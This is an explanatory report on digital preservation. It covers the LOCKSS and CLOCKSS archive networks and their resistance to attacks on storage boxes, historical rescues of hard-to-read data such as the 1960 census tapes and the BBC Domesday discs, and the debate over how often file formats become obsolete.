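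Under the 2003 design, as its creators acknowledged, a few dozen hostile machines could send so many pointless requests that 1,000 boxes had no time left for their own polls. Ordinary decay would then do the damage while no box was checking, so the attackers would not need to alter anything. Giuli and colleagues revised the protocol to prevent this. For each archival unit, a box accepted at most one invitation a day from boxes that were unknown or that had asked for more votes than they had given. The poller also collected votes one at a time over the whole three months, so it no longer needed to find ten boxes free at once. It sometimes requested a repair it didn't need, partly because a procedure used only in emergencies may well fail when it is needed.

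A simulation ran the new version on 100 boxes for two years. Each box held 600 archival units, and each disk had one damaged block every five years. The table gives the average proportion of damaged copies over the two years.

| Attack on all 100 boxes | Damaged copies per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Continuous flood of worthless invitations | 5.9 |
| Continuous flood of polls in which the attackers do all the required work | 6.2 |
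| Repeated 180-day cuts in all communication, with 30 days between them | 35 |

Even the last attack, far larger than any seen in practice at the time, left more than 99.6% of copies good. It did more harm than the others because it stopped the polls, whereas the floods mostly wasted computing time. A library's readers could still open its local copy throughout.

In their 2003 simulations, Maniatis and colleagues assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software, so that a flaw in one would give an attacker control of only some of the boxes. But *Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 every LOCKSS network was running the same program. An attacker who found a serious flaw in it might capture far more than 34% of the boxes, and the simulations don't show that the archive would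 be safe in that case.

### The networks today

Two large networks, the Global LOCKSS Network and CLOCKSS, use the software. Libraries run the Global LOCKSS Network for their own readers. The LOCKSS Program reported 80 libraries and a catalogue from 740 publishers in June 2024, and still reported 80 libraries in August 2026. Rosenthal and colleagues counted nearly 150 boxes in 2015, so the network seems to have shrunk considerably, though their figure counts machines rather than libraries. CLOCKSS has grown from 53 million articles, according to its *Annual Update 2022-23*, to 65 million from 818 publishers now, according to its *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*.

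| | Global LOCKSS Network | CLOCKSS |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each title | Up to 80, depending on how many libraries choose it | 12, at research libraries around the world |
| Who runs the boxes | Each library separately | A central staff |
| Holdings | 13,200 journals and other serials, 23,600 books | 65 million journal articles, 586,900 books |
| Who can read them | The library's own users, if the publisher's site fails or the subscription ends | Nobody until the publisher stops providing access, then everybody |

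CLOCKSS calls the event that opens a title to the public a trigger, and its board must approve each one. *The CLOCKSS Archive* (Van Dyck, 2018) describes one from December 2017. The publisher SAGE had acquired a group of journals and decided to stop publishing 21 of them or providing access to them, so CLOCKSS put its copies online for anyone to read. It has now opened 82 titles this way, which is perhaps the most direct evidence that the copies are usable.

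There is good evidence that the bits stay intact, though most of it comes from the operators. Each CLOCKSS box polls each archival unit about once every 100 days, so with 12 boxes, some copy of each unit is checked about every eight days. In a 59-day sample, staff recorded more than 40,000 completed polls, and the overwhelming majority showed complete agreement. They attributed most of the exceptions to boxes that were still collecting the material. In 2014 the Center for Research Libraries, an American library consortium, gave CLOCKSS what Rosenthal calls the first perfect score in its audit category for technology and security, and it gave CLOCKSS full marks there again in 2018. Those scores rate systems and procedures but don't measure how often files are lost.

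Unlike the original design, CLOCKSS is a closed network in which each box uses a digital certificate to prove its identity to the others. Strangers can't join, so the staff left out the defences against false identities. The certificates depend on private keys of the kind the 2003 design avoided, but that may well be a reasonable trade for only 12 centrally managed machines. The 2003 results for 1,000 boxes don't apply to a network this small, where a third of the boxes is four machines.

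Much material never reaches any such archive. The LOCKSS Program reports that in June 2024, about 76% of the 381,817 online serials and similar publications tracked by the international registry of serial numbers were in none of the archives that report to the registry, and under 6% were in three or more. It also cites a 2024 study by Martin Paul Eve, which found that about 28% of 7.4 million scholarly works, mostly articles, were in no recognised archive. This share is lower partly because large publishers produce most of the articles and are more likely to preserve them. For small publications, the most likely cause of loss is that nobody made a second copy.

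### Why independence matters more than the number of copies

Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in any year. At the end of each year, the archive replaces any lost copy from a surviving one. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Much of the protection comes from the yearly check. If nobody checked for ten years, each copy would have about a 9.6% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three would be about one in 1,100. With yearly checks and repairs, the chance of losing all three over the same ten years is about one in 100,000.

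If a single cause can also destroy all three copies together, and does so on average once in a thousand years, the yearly risk of total loss rises from 0.000001 to about 0.001001, roughly a thousandfold. That cause might be a bug in software that every site runs, or the failure of the one organisation that pays for them all. A fourth copy would cut the independent part of the risk to one in a hundred million, but the total would still be about one in a thousand. To reduce it further, the archive has to make the shared cause rarer or keep a copy that the cause can't affect.

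*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* includes hidden damage and linked failures in a mathematical model of replicated storage, and ranks economic failures as the biggest threat. The Global LOCKSS Network has some protection against economic failures because each library pays for its own box, so one library's budget cut removes only one copy. CLOCKSS spreads its copies across continents, but one organisation with one staff runs them all. When its boxes were wearing out in 2016, Rosenthal described a programme to replace them in stages. The first new machines each had 36 drives of a single model, but the staged replacement at least means that the drives won't all reach old age together.

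Because the libraries collected the file separately, agreement between their copies is usually good evidence that they have the right one. But polling, like a checksum, can't detect a mistake made before the copying. If a publisher posts a truncated article on its website and every library collects it, all their copies will match.

Format obsolescence, when no software within practical reach can read a format any longer, is a shared cause of this sort. If all 12 CLOCKSS boxes hold a report written in a discontinued word processor, and the last program able to open it stops working, no byte changes on any box. The copies still match at the next poll, so it raises no alarm. A repair wouldn't help, because every other box holds the same unreadable file. Keeping eighty copies instead of three doesn't make this any less likely.

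Independent libraries may give some protection that the poll doesn't measure. One of 80 libraries might still have an old computer in a storeroom, or a staff member who remembers the format. But the boxes compare only checksums, so the votes and repairs can't show which library that is.

The networks treat handling formats as a separate job. CLOCKSS says that it keeps material in its original format and also converts it to new ones to keep it usable. *Networks*, the LOCKSS Program's list of other groups that use the software, describes a Canadian network for government documents whose mission includes both format conversion and geographically dispersed servers. Converting files can conflict with keeping the bits intact. If one library converted the old report and stored the readable version in place of the original, the new file's checksum would no longer match those of the other libraries'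 copies. At the next poll, that library's box would lose by a landslide, classify the readable file as damaged and replace it with the unreadable one. LOCKSS engineers have tried to avoid this by converting a file only when a reader requests it, which leaves the stored bytes unchanged.

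## What happened when data survived but could not be read?

Writers who warn about unreadable data often cite the same few examples: a census, a pair of videodiscs, some NASA tapes and the personnel files of a state that no longer exists. In each case most of the recording survived, but people had to find or rebuild something else before they could use it. Detailed accounts by several of the rescuers contradict some of the best-known versions of these stories.

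### The 1960 United States census

The Census Bureau tabulated the 1960 census by computer and kept the summary files on tape. In 1975 it still had 7,297 tapes that needed an obsolete drive, the UNIVAC II-A. A reviewer from the National Archives picked out seven series of files with long-term value, which took up 642 tapes.

Adams and Brown (2000), in *Myths and Realities About the 1960 Census*, used internal letters and memoranda to piece together what followed. The bits were mostly sound, but the bureau came close to having no drive that could read them. By 1979 it had copied 640 of the 642 tapes to a modern format. According to Ruggiero's *Conservazione delle memorie digitali rischi ed emergenze*, a set of six case studies for the Italian institute that runs the national library catalogue, the bureau could do this because it found some old drives still in use on a system that also had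 newer ones. Ruggiero found no record of the cost.

The other two tapes had disappeared, along with 7,488 of about 1.5 million records. Another 1,575 records had decayed too far to copy, bringing the total loss to about 0.6%. Obsolete drives made the job harder, but the losses came from poor stock-keeping and physical decay.

The popular version is more dramatic. In 1985 an American committee on government records reported that by the mid-1970s only two machines could still read the tapes, one at the Smithsonian and one in Japan. Invention & Technology's *Where Have All Our Records Gone?* repeats the story, although it gives a recovery rate of 99%. Ten years later, a task force on digital archiving wrote in a draft report that obsolescence had caused the loss of much of the census data. Adams objected, and the final report used parts of an account that she and Brown had written. Both worked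 for the National Archives, which had a reputation to defend, but the files they cite are open to the public. None of those files mentions a computer in Japan or at the Smithsonian.

Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, gave a more careful account in *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999). He called the case "a narrow escape" and added that apparently nothing irreplaceable was lost, since the bureau had the original returns on microfilm.

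That microfilm later helped recover records missing from a different file, which held answers to the longer questionnaire given to a quarter of households. IPUMS's *1960 Data Restoration Project*, from a census data group at the University of Minnesota, reports that the file lacked about 75,000 household records, mainly from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. National Archives staff scanned the microfilmed forms, and Census Bureau staff turned the images back into data. The 0.6% therefore describes the 642 tapes, not everything the bureau once held from 1960.

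### The BBC Domesday discs

In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by surveying Britain again. Schools across the country sent photographs and descriptions of their areas, and the BBC added maps, statistics and news film. The Register's *BBC Domesday Project saved* (2003) reports 50,000 photographs and 250,000 screens of text on two videodiscs. Reading the discs required a specially equipped BBC microcomputer and a new kind of Philips disc player, together costing about £4,000. Few schools could afford that, and other media soon replaced the discs. The drive was again the layer at risk, along with the software, which ran only on school computers of the time.

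The discs became famous because people compared them with the book. The original Domesday Book is in heavily abbreviated Latin, so a modern reader needs a good deal of training to interpret it, but no machine. The University of Michigan School of Information's *CAMiLEON project cracks twentieth-century "Domesday book"* (2002) begins by mistakenly saying that anyone who understands Old English can easily read it.

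The discs could still be read, though with difficulty. *Domesday Redux*, published in *Ariadne*, is an account by three of the rescuers: Jeffrey Darlington of the National Archives in London, Andy Finney, who had produced the original videodiscs, and the software developer Adrian Pearce. In 2002 Darlington found that a system presented to the head of the archives in 1986 still worked. Pearce found another in storage at the University of Brighton. But the machines were fragile, and wear had made even loading a disc a delicate operation.

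CAMiLEON, a joint project of the universities of Leeds and Michigan, was one of two groups that worked on the rescue. It used one of the surviving players to copy the data from the discs, and in December 2002 it demonstrated an emulator of the original system. Its project manager, Paul Wheatley, told The Independent that emulation could preserve even very complex material.

Pearce instead wrote new software to display the old data. He connected the Brighton machine to a PC and copied the files, some of which took more than 50 hours. The strain destroyed the old computer's main circuit board, and he had to find another. He now had more than 300 megabytes of text and raw bytes, but no technical documentation. He worked out the structure by looking for patterns in the bytes, consulting 1980s programming textbooks and watching how the original system behaved. The search index stored only the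 stems of words, and he could rebuild it because Martin Porter, who had devised the original method, had recently published a modern version.

For the pictures, Finney looked for the master videotapes. The earliest copies were in the loft of Peter Armstrong, who had led the project in 1986, and the BBC still had equipment that could play them. The images from the tapes were noticeably better than those on the discs. This caused some disagreement because the CAMiLEON team regarded the slight faults in the disc images as part of the original experience.

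Pearce's version took sixteen months. The three rescuers give no total cost, but they concede that the project might seem expensive and advise against using it as a model for routine work. The version that the National Archives put on public display covered only the disc of local material, not the one with national statistics and news film. Some original equipment has lasted much longer than people expected in 2002. The Centre for Computing History's *The BBC Domesday System* lists three working systems at the museum and an emulation online, though the discs are beginning to deteriorate.

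### NASA's Lunar Orbiter tapes

In 1966 and 1967, five Lunar Orbiter spacecraft photographed the Moon to help NASA choose landing sites for Apollo. Each spacecraft developed its film, scanned it and radioed the scans to Earth, where ground stations recorded the signal on tape. At the time, NASA mostly used photographic copies made from the signal, and these copies lost some of the detail.

Playing the tapes required an Ampex FR-900, a drive about the size of a refrigerator that few organisations had ever owned. Nancy Evans, an archivist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, kept the tapes from being thrown away in the 1980s. She acquired several surplus drives and stored them at her home for years, but couldn't get enough money to restore them. Rothenberg mentions a similar lack of money for other NASA tapes, which were ageing and which nobody had paid to copy.

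In 2007 the engineer Dennis Wingo and the journalist Keith Cowing took up the project. They moved the equipment into a disused McDonald's at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Their team repaired a drive with parts from the others and built a new demodulator, the circuit that recovers the picture signal from the recording. In November 2008 NASA released the first restored image, which showed the Earth above the Moon's horizon. The project spent several more years on the remaining tapes, with money from NASA and later from public donations.

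The recordings were analogue, although people often describe this as a rescue of digital data, so there was no file format to decipher or code list to find. The case is good evidence about obsolete drives, but it has little to do with the formats and codes needed to interpret digital data. If the recovery had failed completely, scientists would have lost the finer detail but not the whole survey, because they already had the photographic copies.

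### The East German personnel files

The Kaderdatenspeicher, or "cadre data store", belonged to the East German Council of Ministers. It recorded the education, career, political posts and family background of people in state offices and the management of the economy. It covered between 90,000 and 330,000 people, depending on the year and the file. After German reunification in 1990, the Federal Archives took over its tapes along with thousands of other East German files.

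The East German data were hard to interpret because their documentation was inadequate, but the tapes themselves were mostly readable. East German mainframes were copies of IBM models, and Wettengel, in *Archivierung digitaler Datenbestände aus der DDR nach der Wiedervereinigung*, stresses that archivists needed no special equipment to read their tapes. Around 10–20% of the tapes had problems, often in only a few blocks, and the archivists could fill most of the gaps from backup copies.

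Early computers had so little memory that programmers replaced most answers with numbers. For example, a six-digit number stood for a town, and readers needed the official directory of municipalities to find out which one. To save more space, the programs usually left out empty fields and put no marker between fields, so someone who didn't know the layout of a record couldn't tell where the town ended and the next answer began. Names were in ordinary text, but most other entries were in compressed binary form.

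East German computer centres had been required to document all this, often in triplicate. After the old government fell, people threw away many of the papers because they didn't know what they were for, deliberately destroyed others, and apparently took some home. Of the East German holdings that the Federal Archives had processed by the end of 1997, only about 20% had come through an orderly handover. About the same share had arrived with almost no documentation or none.

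Wettengel describes how archivists rebuilt the missing documentation for these holdings:

1. They printed the labels and first blocks of each tape, which gave the file names and some basic facts about the contents.
2. They searched the computer centres' reports to their superiors for record layouts and code lists.
3. They compared related databases, since offices that exchanged data must have shared many of the same codes.
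4. They matched the layout to the data one field at a time.
5. They asked former programmers about whatever was still missing, especially the compression methods.

Ruggiero credits the reconstruction of the Kaderdatenspeicher to paper records that revealed the database's structure without directly describing it, and to former computer-centre staff who remembered how the compression worked. Wettengel gives no figure for the cost, but calls such reconstruction very laborious when it succeeds at all. The unit responsible for electronic files began work in 1991 and was still finishing the East German transfers at the end of 1997.

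Some accounts misidentify the database. The outline of the University of Glasgow's *Digital Archaeology* project on data rescue refers to the German archives saving "Stasii tapes", which probably means these civilian files. But the Stasi (East Germany's secret police), the Communist party, the army and the police did not contribute their staff records to the database, according to Salheiser (2009), in *Handling Ideological Bias and Shifting Validity of Longitudinal Data*. In February 1990, before reunification, an advisory council had ordered the erasure of electronic security files.

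Salheiser, a sociologist who used the database for research, found that documentation was "not exactly scarce", which sounds more hopeful than Wettengel's account. Both accounts can be right, since Salheiser was writing about one database after years of further searching, and he adds that researchers often had to reconstruct decisive details from the data and from historical study. By combining the yearly versions, his group assembled records on nearly 700,000 people.

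The group could not fully recover some facts because the files had never contained them. Officials sometimes recorded a working-class background for people from middle-class families. Researchers found evidence of this by comparing the official entries on party secretaries with life histories the secretaries had written themselves. The researchers can only estimate how many false entries remain.

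### What the rescuers needed

In a set of excavation records from the Newham Museum in London, archaeologists had used a code to describe each bone from a cemetery of several hundred burials. When others examined the files after the museum closed, they had no list of what the codes meant, and nobody found one. They could identify only one bone with any certainty, a kneecap, because someone had mentioned it in a free-text note.

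| Failed layer | Case | What people used to recover the data |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1960 census | Old drives still in use |
| Drive | Lunar Orbiter | Surplus drives, spare parts and a new demodulator |
| Drive and software | BBC Domesday | Working original systems, master tapes and people from the 1986 project |
| Documentation | Kaderdatenspeicher | Related paper files and former computer-centre staff |
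| Documentation | Newham cemetery | Nothing sufficient survived |

A single working drive can read every tape made for it, so the U.S. Census Bureau needed only a few machines to save hundreds of tapes. But a code list may explain only one database. The archivists in Germany could sometimes infer codes from other files because a centralised state had required its offices to use common codes. No one found related files that could explain the Newham records. A surviving description can also be wrong. The Census Bureau warns researchers that some of its recovered files may not match their paper descriptions.

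People's memories mattered even more in Ruggiero's other cases. Neapolis was a database of archaeological and artistic sites around Vesuvius. The authority in charge of Pompeii switched off the computer in 1989 because it had neither the money nor the staff to run it. When the authority wanted the data back in 1999, restarting the old system would have cost too much. Recovery took about two years and depended on finding a similar computer and people who had worked on the original project. In Antwerp, archivists recovered three of four early versions of the city's website from undocumented backup tapes, mainly because some staff remembered procedures that nobody had written down. The fourth version was lost because someone had overwritten its tape.

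All these people were available because the rescues began within a working lifetime. Pearce could use Porter's published method and Armstrong's tapes because only sixteen years had passed. If he had started a century later, he might have had the same bytes but would have had to rely entirely on written evidence. Rothenberg gives the much older example of Egyptian hieroglyphs, which nobody had been able to read for more than 13 centuries when French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in 1799. Scholars could use the stone as a key because it carried the same text in Greek, which people could still read.

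### Why famous rescues give no failure rate

These cases show in some detail how people can lose the ability to interpret intact data. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other files became unreadable or how many stayed usable without special effort.

In 1999 Rothenberg could find few well-documented, undisputed cases of important digital material lost for good. He suggested that this might be because people tend to rescue documents they recognise as important while these are still retrievable, and may realise only too late that others mattered. The small number of known cases therefore may not mean that archivists had exaggerated the danger.

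Other researchers had trouble finding cases. Luciano Scala, who directed the institute that published Ruggiero's study, had hoped to include more than six. The team looked only at public cases with official records, and even then often couldn't gather enough information to describe what had happened. Scala thought most cases remained unfound, though six are too few to estimate how many there are.

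Ross and Gow (1999), in *Digital Archaeology*, the report of the Glasgow project, also found information about data loss very hard to obtain. They quote a survey of 50,000 clients by the data recovery company Ontrack, which attributed 44% of losses to hardware or system faults, 32% to human error, 14% to software faults, 7% to viruses and 3% to natural disasters. These categories add up to 100%, and none covers lost documentation or obsolete formats. That doesn't mean such losses are rare, since a company with a broken disk is much more likely to call a recovery firm than an archive with a missing code list is.

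News reports often don't distinguish unreadable data from data that nobody has paid to read. The Los Angeles Times' *Nation's History Fades Away as Data Is Lost on Computer Tapes* (1991) described government tapes that had become unreadable because agencies had changed their systems and lacked the money and knowledge to translate the old data. Much the same description would have fitted the census tapes in 1975, but the bureau finished copying nearly all of them in 1979.

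The choice of cases can therefore make the problem look either worse or better than it is. Journalists prefer stories with striking details, such as a Norman king or a last machine in Japan, to stories about files that opened normally. But every rescue began with someone who thought the data were worth the effort, so published cases probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. Archives may also discard the hardest cases. The German Federal Archives' rules allowed staff to throw away data that lacked adequate documentation, though they made exceptions for East German files of particular historical importance.

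Some preservation failures go unreported, and may even be counted as successes, because nobody notices them. The US National Archives held records of American bombing missions over Southeast Asia in a database format that the Defense Department had stopped supporting, so staff converted them to a format that did not depend on the old software. Bomb disposal teams in Laos later used the converted coordinates to search for unexploded bombs and found that the locations were wrong. According to Ruggiero, the conversion had introduced the errors, and nobody had discovered them for nearly 25 years. The archives could correct the errors only because staff had also kept the original data and regularly copied it to new media.

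To find out how often data become unreadable, researchers would have to try to open and interpret everything in a collection, or in a random sample of it. Archives have occasionally done at least part of this. Pearson and Doig's *Tales from "THE disK FILES"* describes a National Archives of Australia project that set out, between 2003 and 2006, to identify the obsolete disks and other digital media in the archives' collection and recover their contents, whether or not anyone had asked for the files.

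## How common is it for file formats to become unreadable?

A few famous rescues aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. There is better evidence about file formats, though people have long disagreed about what it means. In 1995, RAND computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg warned in *Scientific American* that changing software would soon make digital documents unreadable. David Rosenthal, a co-founder of LOCKSS, has argued since the 2000s that this hardly ever happens to widely used formats. Events have mostly supported Rosenthal's view of those formats, but there is much less evidence about formats with few users.

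### Rothenberg's prediction

Rothenberg imagined his grandchildren finding a CD in his attic in 2045, with a letter saying that a document on it would lead them to his fortune. Even with a working drive, they would need the right software. In his view, a document file is in effect a program, and the document exists only while suitable software runs it. Word processors store layout codes and spreadsheets store formulas that other programs can't interpret. He expected those programs to disappear, because the industry was changing too fast for standards to last and new kinds of software often dropped support for files from the programs they replaced. He thought it "naive to believe" that any way of encoding documents would stay readable for very long. In a later report, he concluded that nobody yet had a viable long-term strategy for keeping digital information readable.

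Jeff Rothenberg's best-known line is that digital information lasts forever "or five years, whichever comes first". In the 1999 version of his article, it appears in a passage about storage media, beside a table giving five years as the average time before a CD, tape or disk becomes obsolete. He gave no figure for file formats, though people on both sides of the debate have treated the line as a forecast about them.

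He thought relational databases, which keep data in linked tables, were the only kind of software with a formal enough basis for a lasting standard. But he expected object-oriented databases to replace them, and warned that data in relational form might then become inaccessible. More than 25 years later, relational databases are still in everyday use.

### Rosenthal's challenge

In *The Half-Life of Digital Formats* (2010), Rosenthal asked for an example of a format in wide use since 1995 whose content people could no longer get at in practice. He excluded older formats, many of which he agreed needed "software archeology", as well as games and copy-protected material, where he thought the main obstacles were legal. Nobody had yet shown him a convincing case. Rosenthal (2010) also described asking the audience at a digital preservation conference whether any of them had been forced to convert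 a widely used format to keep it legible, and none had. In his journal article of the same year, *Format obsolescence* (2010), he concluded that obsolescence is rare and happens to rare formats.

Rosenthal then made a rough estimate of how long formats last. He reckoned that if there were 100 widely used formats in 1995, with a half-life of 100 years, about seven should have died by 2010. If each format had the same chance of dying every year, the expected number would be nearer ten, and the chance of no deaths would be about one in 33,000. He knew of none, so he was fairly confident that the half-life was longer than a century.

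The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. He guessed the figure of 100 formats and thought it was probably too low. A constant yearly risk is hard to justify when none of the formats was more than a few decades old. The count of zero depends on how a dead format is defined, which turned out to be the main point of disagreement.

Rosenthal cared about how often formats become obsolete because preparing for it costs money. If dealing with an obsolete format will cost a dollar in 100 years, and savings earn 3% a year after inflation, an archive needs to set aside only about five cents today. Spending more than that on preparations is wasteful, even if they are certain to work. He believed archives were losing far more material by failing to collect it than they would ever lose to obsolete formats. In *Rob Sharpe's Case For Format Migration* (2010), Rosenthal compared Portico, a journal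 archive that prepares its files for conversion, with the Internet Archive, which doesn't. Portico cost about 20 times as much per byte. He called the comparison coarse, and the two organisations differ in many other ways.

Waiting makes sense only if the repair won't become much harder in the meantime. That is reasonable to assume for a format with several published programs that can read it, but it would have been a poor assumption for the East German personnel files, because archivists needed help from programmers who were still alive.

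### Why people keep old formats readable

Rothenberg's fears fitted the computers of his time. In a talk for the Library of Congress, *How are we “Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents”?* (2009), Rosenthal recalled a market split between several kinds of processor and operating system, with Word competing against WordPerfect and Excel against Lotus 1-2-3. Most formats belonged to a single program, whose owner could change them at will. Microsoft had a reason to do so, because people with an old copy of Word had to buy an upgrade when it couldn't open documents from a colleague's new copy.

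That was a nuisance for office workers, but it did little harm to archives, because the new copy of Word could still open the old documents. Archives have a problem when new software stops opening old files, and a company that does this annoys its customers. Microsoft took a small step toward this in 2008, but according to Reich and Rosenthal (2025), in *Cliff Lynch's festschrift*, the reaction was so hostile that the company gave up.

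The Web strengthened the incentive to keep old formats readable. People who publish a page want as many readers as possible, and many independently written programs can read the common web formats. If one browser stopped displaying old pages, its users could switch to another. A change to HTML, the language of web pages, that broke old pages would require all the browser makers to agree to change together. Rosenthal therefore compares web formats to network protocols, the rules that let computers exchange data. IPv6, a new version of the Internet's addressing system, dates from December 1995 and has spread slowly because so many separate systems need updating and nobody can switch them all at once.

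Rosenthal's other argument is about open-source software, whose source code anyone may copy and change. If the developers of an open-source program that reads a format lose interest, somebody else can take the code and build the program again. Rosenthal considers a format safe once it has such a program. His example is the Unix file system that Kirk McKusick worked on for 30 years, which could still read every disk it had ever written.

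This is a good explanation of why popular formats last, but an open-source file reader still needs a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), an operating system and a machine. Publishing the code shifts the dependence onto things that far more people have an interest in maintaining, but doesn't remove it.

### What archived web pages show

The largest count of formats is the British Library's *Formats over Time* (Jackson, 2012). It covers over 2.5 billion resources (pages, images and other files) that crawlers collected from the UK web between 1996 and 2010. Jackson identified their formats with two programs, DROID and Apache Tika, which look in each file for a signature, a sequence of bytes that files in a particular format normally have at a known place. DROID can distinguish many versions of the same format, while Tika recognises a broader range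 of formats.

Tika failed to identify about 1% of the resources and DROID about 10%, but these files weren't necessarily unreadable. DROID missed 1.3 million PDFs that Tika recognised, apparently because it required an exact end-of-file marker that many usable PDFs lack. It also labelled almost 3 million files as an old Macintosh picture format when Tika identified them as JPEGs. DROID's signature for the Macintosh format was a single byte, so many kinds of files matched it by chance.

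Jackson measured each format's lifespan as the number of years between its first and last appearance in the collection. He found 47 formats that had lasted 15 years, the full span of the collection. From 1997 on, roughly six new formats appeared each year and two disappeared. Old versions of formats also stayed in use. The crawlers found two versions of HTML in use in 1996 and six in 2010, while the number of PDF versions rose from three to eleven. A new version typically dominated for a few years and then declined very slowly.

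The longest-lived formats were also far more common than the others. Jackson took this as a sign of network effects, meaning that a format becomes more useful, and so harder to abandon, as more people adopt it. Part of the pattern may come from how he measured lifespans. A crawler can easily miss a rare format in its early and late years, which makes it look shorter-lived than it was.

Jackson concluded that most formats last much longer than five years, but he listed several biases. The crawlers had limits on size and scope, and he didn't look inside compressed archives. A file's crawl date could also be years after its creation date.

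The bigger problem is that Jackson counted which formats were present but didn't try to open the files. In *Formats through time* (2012), Rosenthal welcomed the results as support for his side. A few days later, he commented under the post that he and Jackson had both been wrong about that, since the data concerned the use of formats and the dispute was over whether people could still read them. Jackson replied that a format can't be obsolete if people are still creating files in it. That's true, but a file crawled in 2010 might have sat untouched on a server since 1998. His data can't show whether anyone could still open files in the formats that had faded away.

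Matt Holden of INA, the French national audiovisual institute, tested this directly on a much smaller collection. According to Rosenthal, Holden checked all 16,813 audio, video and image files that INA held from the French web of 1996 and 1997 for formats that would now cause trouble. He found one, a video format called VivoActive, which accounted for 34 files, or 0.2%. Holden could play and convert even those with a free program, MPlayer, after some work with 32-bit and 64-bit software libraries.

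Audio and video from the Web's first years should have been among the files most likely to fail, so Holden's finding supports Rosenthal more strongly than Jackson's much larger count does. Some doubt remains, because Holden wrote that the vast majority could "apparently" still be rendered, and a file that opens may not look or sound as it originally did. The juggling also shows that an open-source reader can need some attention after only 15 years.

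By then some people who worked on format registries had moved towards Rosenthal's view. A file format researcher at the UK National Archives, which runs the PRONOM registry, commented on the same post that concern about obsolescence had been out of proportion to the threat. PRONOM's staff had turned from predicting which formats were at risk to identifying formats more accurately.

### What counts as obsolete

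Rosenthal's opponents disputed his definition of an obsolete format more than his evidence. He counted a format as obsolete only if current software could not display its content. In *Do we need active preservation?* (2010), Rob Sharpe of Tessella, a company that sold preservation systems to national archives, proposed a looser definition: "a format for which no supported software that can interpret it exists". His example was Microsoft Project 98, a planning program. He said a lot of Tessella's old information was trapped in its files.

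A reader soon challenged the example in a comment on Rosenthal's *A Puzzling Post From Rob Sharpe* (2010), pointing to at least two products sold as able to open Project 98 files. Sharpe replied that he had confused the versions. The problem files came from before Project 98, and Tessella could open them only with Project 98 itself, which Microsoft had stopped supporting eight years earlier. Rosenthal answered that an open-source tool could read the older format too, but Sharpe said its developers didn't claim it handled the versions he meant. Tessella could therefore still read its files, but it depended on unsupported software.

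Sharpe's more general criticism was that the challenge was circular. He complained that whenever someone suggested a dead format, people dismissed it as too old or not popular enough, which left only the claim that popular modern formats aren't obsolete. The comments on Rosenthal's half-life post give Sharpe some support. One reader mentioned the raw image files from the Canon PowerShot G1, a consumer camera released in 2000, whose official software ran only on discontinued operating systems. Another recalled QuarkXPress page layouts that a newer version of the program couldn't open. Rosenthal replied that camera and typesetting formats belonged to particular applications and so weren't widely used in his sense.

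Rosenthal's challenge could have been met, since a format could have been popular across the whole Web and still have become unreadable. But Rosenthal also decided which formats counted as widely used, sometimes after seeing the example. Sharpe made a similar point about archives, which had converted few files to keep them readable. Many archives accepted only formats they already considered safe, so they would seldom have needed to convert files even if other formats often became unreadable.

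Both men had a stake in the question. Sharpe's employer sold file-conversion software, and Rosenthal had spent years defending LOCKSS against critics who said it wasn't "real digital preservation" because it did so little about formats.

Andrew Jackson agreed with Rosenthal on the facts, writing in *Is obsolescence overrated?* that nobody had yet named an obsolete format that held up to scrutiny. But in *Format Obsolescence and Sustainable Access*, he argued that librarians should ask whether their own readers can open a format. He could compile an open-source program from its source code, but most of the British Library's readers could not. If the library couldn't afford to provide a usable tool for an uncommon format, those readers would lose access to the content, even if a program that could open it existed. He called such a format obsolete at the institutional level.

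In *Defining File Format Obsolescence*, Pearson and Webb (2008) of the National Library of Australia distinguished obsolete formats, which nobody can display, from obsolescent ones, which people are likely to lose access to soon enough that action is needed now. They also argued that the risk varies between archives, since one may keep an old program running long after everyone else has abandoned it, while another may lack software that is common elsewhere. The risk is greater for an archive with only one way to open a file than for one with several.

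In a 2012 case, a patient named Andrew Brown asked to see an eight-year-old ultrasound scan of his heart that the Worcestershire Royal Hospital had on file. Rosenthal, citing The Register, reported that the hospital's computers could no longer read the format and that recreating the image would cost around £2,000. Rosenthal doubted that this was true format obsolescence, but it was by Pearson and Webb's standard, at least in that hospital.

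### The end of Flash

Almost everyone on the Web once used Flash, Adobe's format for animations, games and interactive pages, but it has since lost its official software. Browsers needed a plugin, a small added program, to display Flash, and in the early 2000s nearly every browser had one. Adobe ended support in December 2020, and browser makers, many of whom regarded the plugin as a security risk, removed it.

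Flash first appeared in 1996, so it falls just outside the wording of the 2010 challenge. In *I Rest My Case* (2020), Rosenthal still accepted that a very widely used web format was becoming obsolete, but claimed that what happened next proved him right. Volunteers were already writing Ruffle, an open-source program that imitates the Flash player. It runs as WebAssembly, a type of code that modern browsers can execute without a plugin (Willison, *Internet Archive Software Library*, 2020). In November 2020 the Internet Archive began using Ruffle to play old animations and games on its pages, starting with a collection of more than 1,000 (Internet Archive, 2020).

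Ruffle could play a large share of old Flash animations but not all of them, and one reader of Rosenthal's post doubted that it would cope with later works, which used a newer version of Flash's programming language. Some publishers converted their Flash pages to video, which removed anything a viewer could click on. In 2021 CNN found that parts of the original online coverage of the September 11 attacks, including material from The Washington Post and ABC News, no longer worked (Slashdot, *Some 9/11 News Coverage is Lost. Blame Adobe Flash*).

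Ruffle can only play the Flash files that survived, and Rosenthal thinks much has probably been lost, though he gives no figure. Until 2016 there was no good format to convert Flash files to, and he says that archives that relied on conversion mostly failed to preserve Flash at all. If so, these archives lost the files because they expected the format to become unreadable.

Whether Flash became obsolete depends on the definition, as it did with Tessella's files:

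| Test for an obsolete format | Pre-1998 Project files, in 2010 | Flash, in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No current software can display it (Rosenthal) | Not obsolete, if an old copy of Project 98 counts | Not obsolete for works that Ruffle can play |
| No supported software can interpret it (Sharpe) | Obsolete, unless a supported reader turns up | Not obsolete while volunteers maintain Ruffle |
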